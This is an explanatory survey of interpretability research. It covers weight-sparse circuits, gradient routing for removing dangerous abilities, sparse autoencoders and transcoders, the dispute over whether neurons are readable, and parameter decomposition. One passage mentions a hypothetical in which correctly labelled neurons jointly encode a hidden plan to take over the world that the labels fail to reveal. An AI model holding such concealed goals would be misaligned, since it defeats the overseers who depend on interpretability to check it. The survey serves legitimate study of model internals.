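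The replication isn't an exact test of the original circuits. It set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, but its author later thought averages might have been more faithful. With averages, however, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. The criticism also applies to the search, not to sparse training itself. It mostly doesn't apply to the bracket experiment, because the predicted mistakes appeared in the full model.

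A researcher who works on a related method replied that his team had seen similar failures. He suggested switching off many sets of nodes outside the circuit, chosen either at random or to cause the most disruption. In the example, restoring the node that subtracts 5 would immediately expose the false circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still claims in its ICML 2026 abstract to validate its circuits "with considerable rigor". That claim is fair for the bracket circuit, but the replication casts doubt on it for circuits supported only by a pruned model's score.

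### Reading one weight at a time

If weights in a sparse model have clear functions, we should be able to describe them without choosing a task or pruning anything. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried this on four models: OpenAI's sparse code model, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model.

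The researchers set one weight to zero, run the model on a large sample of text and record the passages where its predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and proposes 100 short rules, written as code, for when the weight matters. The researchers keep the best. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from", which Python uses to load other code.

To score a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and see how much of the damage this repairs. They then do the reverse, keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply. The score is

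the smaller of (share repaired by the rule) and (1 − share repaired by its opposite).

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. If keeping the weight only where the rule applies cuts that rise to 1 unit, the reduction is 90%. If keeping it only where the rule does not apply cuts the rise to 8 units, the reduction is 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and the rule applies to no more than half of all positions. Without the limit on positions, a rule that applied everywhere would get a perfect score.

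The table shows the share of non-zero feed-forward weights that passed. The last column uses ten new text samples and counts a weight only if its average score passes and is reliably better than chance.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
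| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Weights in the sparse model were about six times as likely to pass the strictest test as those in the other.

The headline figures vary between versions of the work. The ICML 2026 abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the column for one new sample. The abstract of the July 2026 paper gives 12–31% for sparse models. The strictest figures, 10–15%, are the safest. They mean that most of the surviving weights still have no reliable description, although about a quarter of those with a large effect on the loss do. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of parameters are interpretable if the zeros are counted too, which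 is true but uninformative because the training method put the zeros there.

Some weights score poorly only because the rules are too simple. One weight in the string-closing circuit matters while a string is still open, but a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98. Allowing rules to look back eight tokens raised the best score to 0.83. Rules of this kind can't capture weights that respond to broader meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

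The test also has an advantage over circuit pruning. The researchers switch a single weight on and off while the rest of the model keeps running, so a search can't get a good score by deleting parts that interfere. But a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it does. Knowing that a weight matters at the word "import" doesn't reveal which predictions it raises or lowers, or why it matters there.

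### Choosing what each part learns

None of these methods lets a developer choose what each part of the network learns, which matters if the aim is to remove an ability. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has proposed module pruning, in which developers delete the module responsible for an unwanted ability from a trained network. This works only if the deletion leaves other abilities intact and no other part of the network can perform the same function, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee either condition.

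In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) separate a network's parts during training. The developer labels some of the data and assigns it to a region of the network. When the network learns from a labelled example, the program multiplies the gradient along each path by a number the developer chose, usually 1 or 0. A zero blocks learning along that path for that example. These multipliers affect only the updates, not the output the network computes for that example.

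A network with two weights, u and v, shows the effect. Its answer to a dangerous question is u + v, the correct answer is 6, and both weights start at zero. Ordinary gradient descent changes them equally, so both end at 3, and deleting v removes only half of the answer. If the developer routes the question to v, the mask multiplies u's gradient by 0 and v's by 1. Then v rises to 6 and u stays at zero, so deleting v removes the whole answer.

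In the same example, the effect of a missing label depends on when the unlabelled copy of the question appears. If the network has already learned the answer through v, the unlabelled copy produces no error, so neither weight changes. If the unlabelled copy comes first, u and v both rise to 3. The answer is then correct, so later labelled copies change neither weight, and deleting v leaves u at 3. Missing labels may therefore do little harm if the chosen region learns the material early, but they can make the method fail if it doesn't.

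Routing may have an advantage over filtering the training data. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole network can learn from it, whereas with routing the chosen region might absorb much of what is learned. A 2025 test of a variant called selective gradient masking removed knowledge of biology from a small language model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, the variant was better than filtering at removing the biology while keeping other knowledge. The removed knowledge was also harder to restore with further training than it was after a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

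Golechha and colleagues hoped that specialised clusters would emerge without labels, but they mostly did not. EMO, the mixture of experts that gives each document its own pool of experts, developed groups for different subjects, but its developers did not choose the subjects. Gradient routing lets developers choose, so they have to decide before training which abilities they may want to remove, and find enough examples of each. They also have to stop the rest of the network from relying on the region they plan to delete. In the two-weight example, if ordinary questions update both weights, deleting v also damages the answers to those questions. A developer can route ordinary data away from v, but some material is hard to assign to either side. A chemistry lesson may help with both medicine and poisons, so deleting v will remove something useful if the lesson was routed there and leave something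 dangerous behind if it was not.

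## Reading the parts: neurons against learned dictionaries

Weight-sparse training and gradient routing only help with networks that are not yet trained. To explain an existing model, a researcher must choose which parts to read. Neurons are the obvious choice because the network computes with them and anyone with the weights can list them. In the early 2020s, many interpretability researchers gave up on neurons and began training separate networks to find better parts. In October 2026, a researcher who had supplied some of the original evidence against neurons argued that he and others had misread it.

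### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, described an InceptionV1 neuron that "responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*).

A neuron like this makes a computation hard to trace. When it is active, a later neuron might be using it as evidence of a cat or of a car, and the activation alone doesn't show which. The ambiguity multiplies along a path, so three neurons in a row, each with two unrelated jobs, allow eight readings.

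*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to pass its signal to a set of dog detectors. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature across the dog detectors so that later neurons could reconstruct it.

Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL.

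### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network gives its features overlapping directions because it has fewer neurons than features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied this in networks small enough to analyse completely.

Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to store three features, each either on (1) or off (0). It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

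- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The stored state is the sum of the directions of the features that are on. The next layer reads a feature with a neuron whose weights are that feature's direction. The neuron outputs zero if its weighted sum is negative.

If only A is on, the state is (1, 0). The totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both on, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features show up but at half strength. If all three are on, the directions cancel, so the state is (0, 0) and every reading is 0.

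The alternative is to give A and B a neuron each and drop C. The network then reads A and B perfectly but can only output a constant for C. If each feature is independently on with probability p, the best constant is p, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). The overlapping arrangement makes no error unless at least two features are on, and its average squared error is 1.5p²(1 + p).

| Chance that each feature is on | Error with three overlapping features | Error with two separate features |
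|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

Interference is therefore tolerable when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Dropping a feature causes errors whenever that feature appears, but overlap causes errors only when two features appear together, which is much rarer. Most concepts are sparse, and very few sentences mention, for example, both spiders and mortgages. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so the interference between any two can be much smaller than in the earlier example.

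In the overlapping arrangement, the first neuron's activation is positive for A and negative for B and C, even if the three have nothing in common. This would explain the cat-and-car neuron. But as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a neuron can respond to several things without superposition. The greenhouse network stored t + m and t − m even though it had two neurons for two variables, enough to give each variable its own.

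### Sparse autoencoders

If a network has packed its features into overlapping directions, a second network might be able to unpack them. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does this for the activations at one place in a model. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and its decoder uses f to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

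ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and together these columns form the dictionary. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and usually a worse reconstruction. Halving every feature strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing x̂ or reducing the number of active features. Barez and colleagues describe a constraint on the length of the directions that prevents this. A version of the SAE called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the K strongest features.

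According to *DECODE* (2026), SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, with fewer than 1% active on any input. Nobody can inspect that many by hand, so researchers have a language model describe them, as Lasy and colleagues did.

### From states to computations

An SAE describes the state of a network at one point, but not how the network got there. Shilov and colleagues criticize SAEs for this, noting that they learn to reconstruct activations rather than to capture the model's computation. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure, but it receives the input to a feed-forward layer and learns to predict the layer's output. If it predicts well, researchers can substitute it for the layer, replacing the original neurons with a sparse list of features.

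Attribution graphs connect these features. To build one, researchers run the model on one prompt, replace the feed-forward layers with transcoders, and hold fixed how much each attention head attends to each token. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, each equal to the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the weight that links the two.

Suppose a feature for "eight legs" receives a total input of 5. A "spider" feature with a strength of 4 and a weight of 1 contributes 4. A "web" feature with a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.75 contributes 1.5. The remaining −0.5 comes from an error node, which represents whatever the transcoders did not reproduce from the original layers. Researchers draw the features as nodes and the contributions as edges, then delete the edges with small contributions.

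The graph shows which steps led to an answer on that prompt. It doesn't explain why the attention heads attended to particular tokens, because the method treats the attention patterns as fixed. If much of the influence on the answer passes through error nodes, the graph also leaves out much of the explanation.

### Faults in the dictionaries

Reconstruction is never perfect. In the three-feature example, an encoder that uses the features' own directions as its weights assigns A and B half their true strength when both are on, so the decoder rebuilds (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87). The error arises because the encoder is too crude to compute the right strengths. The dictionary is correct, since adding A and B at full strength gives the right state.

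In some models, a few activations are vastly larger than the rest and may also dominate the squared error. If one number is usually about 1,000 and the others are about 1, a 1% mistake on the large number adds 100 to the squared error, whereas missing one of the others completely adds 1. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs in which the dominant direction bypasses the dictionary. Descriptions of the most important features then predicted when those features were active more accurately in GPT-2, three Pythia models and one Qwen model, but less accurately in Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller of two Gemma models. Using the new features instead of the old ones changed average accuracy on four text-classification tasks by less than one percentage point.

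A second fault is feature splitting. A small dictionary may have one feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. That split is harmless, but *DECODE* warns of incoherent splits, which mislead anyone who assumes that a single feature covers the whole concept. A researcher who switches off the feature labelled "deception" may leave two others active that do the same thing. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary, so the number of features isn't a fact about the model. Patrick Leask and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of a 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

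Training adds more variation, because an SAE starts from random weights and many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different results when they mapped the same model. Features also turned out to be vaguer than their labels. One that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text unrelated to religion.

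In an ordinary model, nobody knows the true features, so a good reconstruction is hard to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids this with a network designed to have known, readable units. The table compares the vectors that dictionaries learned with the vectors the network uses for its output. A match of 1 means each true vector has a learned vector pointing in the same direction, and 0 means the closest one is at right angles.

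| Dictionary | Features active at once | Normalised squared error | Match with true vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 4 | 6.8% | 0.38 |
| SAE | 16 | 2.5% | 0.47 |
| Transcoder | 4 | 2.4% | 0.66 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 0.7% | 0.72 |

An SAE with a reconstruction error of 2.5% had an average match of 0.47 with the true vectors, which corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees. Transcoders did better on both measures but still only approximated the true vectors. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the parts the network uses.

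Dictionaries have also disappointed in practice. In *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes to a rap about interpretability research, Christopher Potts of Stanford points out that SAEs did worse than even simple baselines on a test called AxBench, though he accepts that the idea behind them is clear and precise. He also repeats the broader complaint that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

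### Cammarata's second look

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers should go back to neurons. Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. Most of its argument against superposition concerns InceptionV1.

He looked again at the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that they share a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Correctly predicting these extra cases supports a label much more than fitting the original images does, because almost any two things have something in common.

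The new label is still compatible with the old one. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. Later neurons may still have to distinguish between the two.

Cammarata also rejects his earlier reading of the car circuit. If the network had spread the car feature across the dog neurons, some later neuron should recombine it, and he found none that did. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition predicts.

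Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After he changed the architecture but kept the model size and training data the same, 99–100% of them were. If the network had mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, these changes should not have helped so much. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. In the smaller ones, he found neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than more mixtures of unrelated things.

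This is a good argument against superposition as the main reason InceptionV1's neurons are hard to interpret. It applies less to language models, which learn far more concepts from far more varied data.

### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation instead of superposition. In this account, a neuron comes to detect more things by adding ones related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each addition is related to the one before, but someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

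Superposition predicts that a neuron's meanings are unrelated things that rarely appear together, whereas recursive generalisation predicts that a chain of related meanings connects them. The links in that chain should also appear in order during training. Cammarata says he has seen neurons develop this way wherever he has looked.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes another example from the essay, a neuron in a large language model that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When decoded and translated, these turned out to involve "pr" words too. A rater who couldn't decode or translate them would have called the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata therefore lists bad tools and bad explanations among the possible reasons why a neuron looks incoherent, along with poor learning, recursive generalisation and superposition.

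A long enough search will find a chain between any two things, such as "cat" to "mouse" to "computer" to "car". Watching the links form during training is a better test than finding them afterwards, because the links then have to appear in a particular order.

Even if every neuron has one meaning, superposition may still occur elsewhere in a model. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 feed-forward neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions. With 192 neurons per dimension, their output directions have to overlap. Cammarata's argument is about whether neurons are readable, and they can be readable even if their output directions overlap.

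### How the audit counted poles

The essay's most quoted figure is Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. He also estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and about 2–4% are not yet understood. These estimates come from what he calls preliminary audits.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in Qwen models calculate two weighted sums, called gate (g) and up (u), and combine them:

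activation = g / (1 + e^(−g)) × u.

The first factor is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large. If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u is −2, it is about −5.7. The neuron adds its output vector to the stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second, and quite different text may trigger the two signs. A neuron with one function at each pole counts as two clean poles in the audit, but describing the whole neuron takes two labels.

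The audit judged each pole by the text around its activations. The result depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how broadly a job is defined. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. The audit's tool also used only the text before each activation, so it reported unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron when the neuron was often just detecting that "boat" came next. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97% are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are considered. He asks readers to treat any single score as a rough indication.

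He also returned to GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, compared with the 1.7% that his OpenAI project could interpret in 2023. Sampling error for 500 neurons is about four percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the difference. A change in criteria might explain part of it, and Mowshowitz warns that the figures for interpretable neurons, which rose from 1.7% to 90% since 2023, aren't directly comparable.

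### The companion paper

On 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

They first tested how many neurons the model needs at once. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. If the initial loss were 2, that would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6% on average. Neurons had most of their effect when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

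The second test examined what a neuron does rather than whether its meanings look related. The researchers traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons used it, then grouped activations with similar circuits into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance, but others had a few. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

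AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which a second model then had to use without seeing the neurons. The second model could tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random text. It could also simulate the neuron's activations token by token. Silencing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and substituting the simulated activations repaired 73% of the part of that damage that was restorable in the test. This result applies only to strong activations. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

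The simulation is the most convincing of these results because it measures how much of the neuron's effect the description captures. Distinguishing text that activates the neuron from random text is a much easier test. The description "American states" would do well on it even for a neuron that responds only to Colorado, because random passages seldom mention any state. Including passages about Utah would show that the description is too broad.

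### Twenty-three models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an informal post on the forum LessWrong from 28 November, extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the team found how many neurons per token it had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number of neurons needed still rose. The same thing happened in all four families of dense models, which run every neuron on every token.

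| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The post also notes that the 92.2% figure excludes the model's always-active shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that expert's neurons included, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When the team ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them.

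The router may also account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. Neurons inside experts look selective when researchers measure them only on the tokens that the router sends to those experts. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the team sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The team has not run this check on the model that Goodfire tested.

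Despite its title, the post doesn't show that neurons are unreadable. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if every one had a clear label, but reading those labels at one per second would take more than three days for a single token. The team plans a separate study of the 90% claim.

### Can people label neurons?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and he doesn't consider the work "a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

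Other studies support his point about definitions. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks descriptions of a neuron into simple conditions and groups them by meaning. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it found about five groups per neuron. One neuron had separate groups for causation and for the use of prepositions. Cammarata might say many such neurons each have one function with offshoots, so his count could differ from *NeuronScope*'s even for the same activations.

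Some mixtures are harder to explain away. *DUNE* (2026) describes three neurons in a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. One responds to web-page styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and a third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third scored 0.93 on an automatic test of its description, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron has one meaning. Cammarata expects larger models to have neurons with narrower meanings.

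Labellers are also unlikely to see patterns in just anything. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, followed the essay's approach to compare four models. AI agents looked at each neuron's 12 strongest and six most negative activations without knowing which model the neuron came from. The set included 96 fakes, each assembled from the passages of different random neurons. The agents didn't find a function in any of the fakes.

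The evidence supports a modest version of Cammarata's claim, that many more neurons in modern language models have a recognisable main job than researchers believed in 2023. The 90% figure is much less certain, because it depends on judgments about what counts as one job.

### What labels leave out

A correct label may cover only part of what a neuron does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a small percentage of its causal effect. The inputs that cause lower activations are often very different, so people can't reliably predict them by looking only at the highest activations.

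This seems to conflict with the finding by Tigges and colleagues that neurons have most of their effect at extreme activations. However, the two studies used different networks and may define "extreme" differently. In a text of a million tokens, a neuron's activation is above its 97th percentile at 30,000 positions, and a label based on the top 20 would ignore almost all of them. Both results suggest that researchers should sample the whole range of activations where a neuron matters, not only the highest ones.

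*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with the main directions along which its activations vary. The most important directions gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Saha and colleagues likewise could separate some functions along directions but not by neuron. Cammarata's work on a retrained InceptionV1 suggests that such results may depend on the architecture, so they may not hold for newer networks.

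For language models, the simulation test is the best available measure of completeness. It repaired 73% of the restorable damage, which leaves roughly a quarter unexplained even for strong activations. That may be enough to identify a neuron's main function, but not to rule out a rare second function, which someone worried about dangerous behaviour would want to do.

### From labels to behaviour

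Even complete labels might not explain what a model does. Nanda imagines a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Correct labels for both neurons would not reveal the plan. Cammarata answers this kind of worry by arguing that understanding accumulates, because each neuron researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing. He thinks mapping the whole network may be easier than searching it for something as vague as deception.

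Some evidence suggests that explanations can be built from neurons. According to the 23-model post, the research group Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. Shilov and colleagues cite work that traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. They also point out that such studies usually rely on a few hand-picked prompts and assume that the model divides its work into the same tasks as people do.

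The choice between neurons and dictionaries may also matter less than the dispute suggests. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". Where that is true, training a transcoder takes a lot of compute just to recover the neurons. Both approaches describe the network's activity, while parameter decomposition tries to split its weights.

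One clear advantage of neurons is that they reproduce the network exactly, with no reconstruction error. But Potts's complaint about SAEs applies equally to neurons, because no one has shown that neuron labels predict a model's behaviour better than simpler methods do. A fair test would give one group of people a model's labels and circuits and another group only examples of its inputs and outputs, then ask both to predict the model's mistakes on new prompts.

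## Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Neuron labels and learned dictionaries describe activations, which are the results of a network's computation on one input. The weights that produce those results are the same for every input, but a network probably doesn't rely on all of them every time. For example, weights that help a model close brackets in code matter little when it is finishing a sentence about a princess. Parameter decomposition tries to write the weights as a sum of parts, called parameter components, only a few of which matter on any one input. Each component is then a candidate for one mechanism, a single piece of the method the network has learned.

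Csordás and colleagues' masks also identified weights that matter for a task, but they kept or removed each weight as a whole. Parameter decomposition can split a single weight among several components, such as a weight of 5 among three components as 3 + 4 − 2.

### Four requirements

Many sets of numbers add up to the right weights, so a decomposition needs further conditions. The most developed version of the method comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and has four requirements:

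1. The components add up to the network's weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Removing the unneeded components, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

For example, in the greenhouse network whose neurons store t + m and t − m, the four weights in the first layer split into one component for the temperature t and one for the moisture m.

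| Weight | Network | Temperature component | Moisture component |
|---|---|---|---|
| From t to neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| From m to neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| From t to neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| From m to neuron 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Each component is a rank-one matrix, so it reads along one direction and writes along one direction. The temperature component reads along (1, 0), which picks out t, and writes t times (1, 1) to the two neurons. The moisture component reads along (0, 1) and writes along (1, −1).

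Suppose only one reading is above zero at a time. For t = 3 and m = 0, both neurons should output 3. The temperature component alone produces this output, and removing all or half of the moisture component changes nothing. If each neuron had its own component, producing the same output would take both components. Splitting the matrix by reading therefore meets the second requirement better than splitting it by neuron.

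The third requirement rules out invented components. A network with a single weight of 1 passes its input through unchanged. Someone could split that weight into components of 1, 1 and −1, and claim that the network uses the first for even inputs, the second for odd inputs and the third never. The components add up to 1, and each input needs only one of them. But restoring the second component on an even input doubles the output, which shows that the claim is false. Without this requirement, a decomposition could have a separate component for every sentence in the training data and reveal nothing about how the network works.

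### From attributions to random ablations

In January 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Each component it produces is a full set of weights for the whole network, so it can span many layers. In the researchers' example, a network's knowledge that the sky is blue may depend on many neurons in several layers, but they argue that a single component could contain it.

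On each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, then ran the network with only the k highest-scoring ones. Training adjusted the components until this reduced network matched the original's output. Other penalties made the components add up to the original weights and kept them simple. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three small test networks with small errors.

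APD had three main faults. It needed a lot of memory, since 1,000 components for a network with 67 million weights would contain 67 billion numbers. It worked only for a narrow range of settings, including k, whose right value nobody knows in advance for a real model. It also relied on gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component, and these estimates are often poor.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed all three faults. Its method, SPD, uses rank-one subcomponents that each belong to a single weight matrix. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. To recover a mechanism that involves several matrices, researchers have to group its subcomponents afterwards.

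SPD also replaces k and the gradient estimates with learned predictions. Small auxiliary networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance, g, which ranges from 0 if the network can do without it to 1 if the network needs all of it. The program then multiplies the subcomponent by

mask = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.6, the mask can be anything from 0.6 to 1. Training penalises both changes in the output and high values of g, so the auxiliary networks learn to give a subcomponent a high g only when removing it would do damage.

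SPD recovered the mechanisms in APD's test networks and in two harder networks where APD had failed. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to transformers, but nobody had yet decomposed a whole language model.

### Searching for the worst ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and their colleagues then developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which fixes two faults in SPD. The first is that random ablations can miss the most damaging combinations. Suppose 100 subcomponents judged unneeded each change a word's score by 0.1, half raising it and half lowering it, so their effects cancel. Random masks typically shift the score by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 that lower it raises it by 5.

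During training, VPD therefore repeatedly adjusts the combination of masks on unneeded subcomponents to make the error as large as possible, then trains the decomposition to withstand those masks. It also keeps some random masks so that ordinary ablations still work.

An unrestricted search would be too strict a test, because any network with superposition has small stray effects that the search could align in this way. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate a decomposition by applying the same masks to every text in a batch, so that the search has to find faults that recur across texts.

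SPD's second fault is that one subcomponent can combine two unrelated mechanisms and still be a rank-one matrix. To discourage this, VPD adds a penalty of roughly n × log₂(1 + n) for each subcomponent, where n is the number of positions in a batch that need it. One subcomponent needed at six positions adds 6 × log₂ 7, or about 16.8. Two needed at three positions each add 2 × 3 × log₂ 4 = 12, so separating the mechanisms lowers the penalty. The researchers don't claim this is the best measure of simplicity, and say finding a general one is still an open problem.

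### A language model in ten thousand pieces

The researchers tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices but not the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents. The model needed an average of 205 at each position, or 2.1% of those in use.

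| Weights used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded subcomponents randomly reduced | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it had the same loss. With only the needed subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 11.8% of its training. That is a substantial drop in ability, although Bushnaq and colleagues note that the figure was only 10% when a sparse autoencoder replaced just one layer of GPT-4.

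The adversarial results are worse. The table shows how far the model's predictions moved from the original's, in KL divergence, as the search for damaging masks got longer. Identical predictions score 0, and giving each of the model's 50,277 tokens equal probability would score at most about 10.8.

| Search steps | Difference from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
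| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A long enough search can thus make the model far worse than random guessing by removing only parts that VPD classified as unnecessary. The decomposition therefore meets the third requirement only when the search is weak. The researchers expect much greater robustness to be possible, but they don't know how much robustness a decomposition needs.

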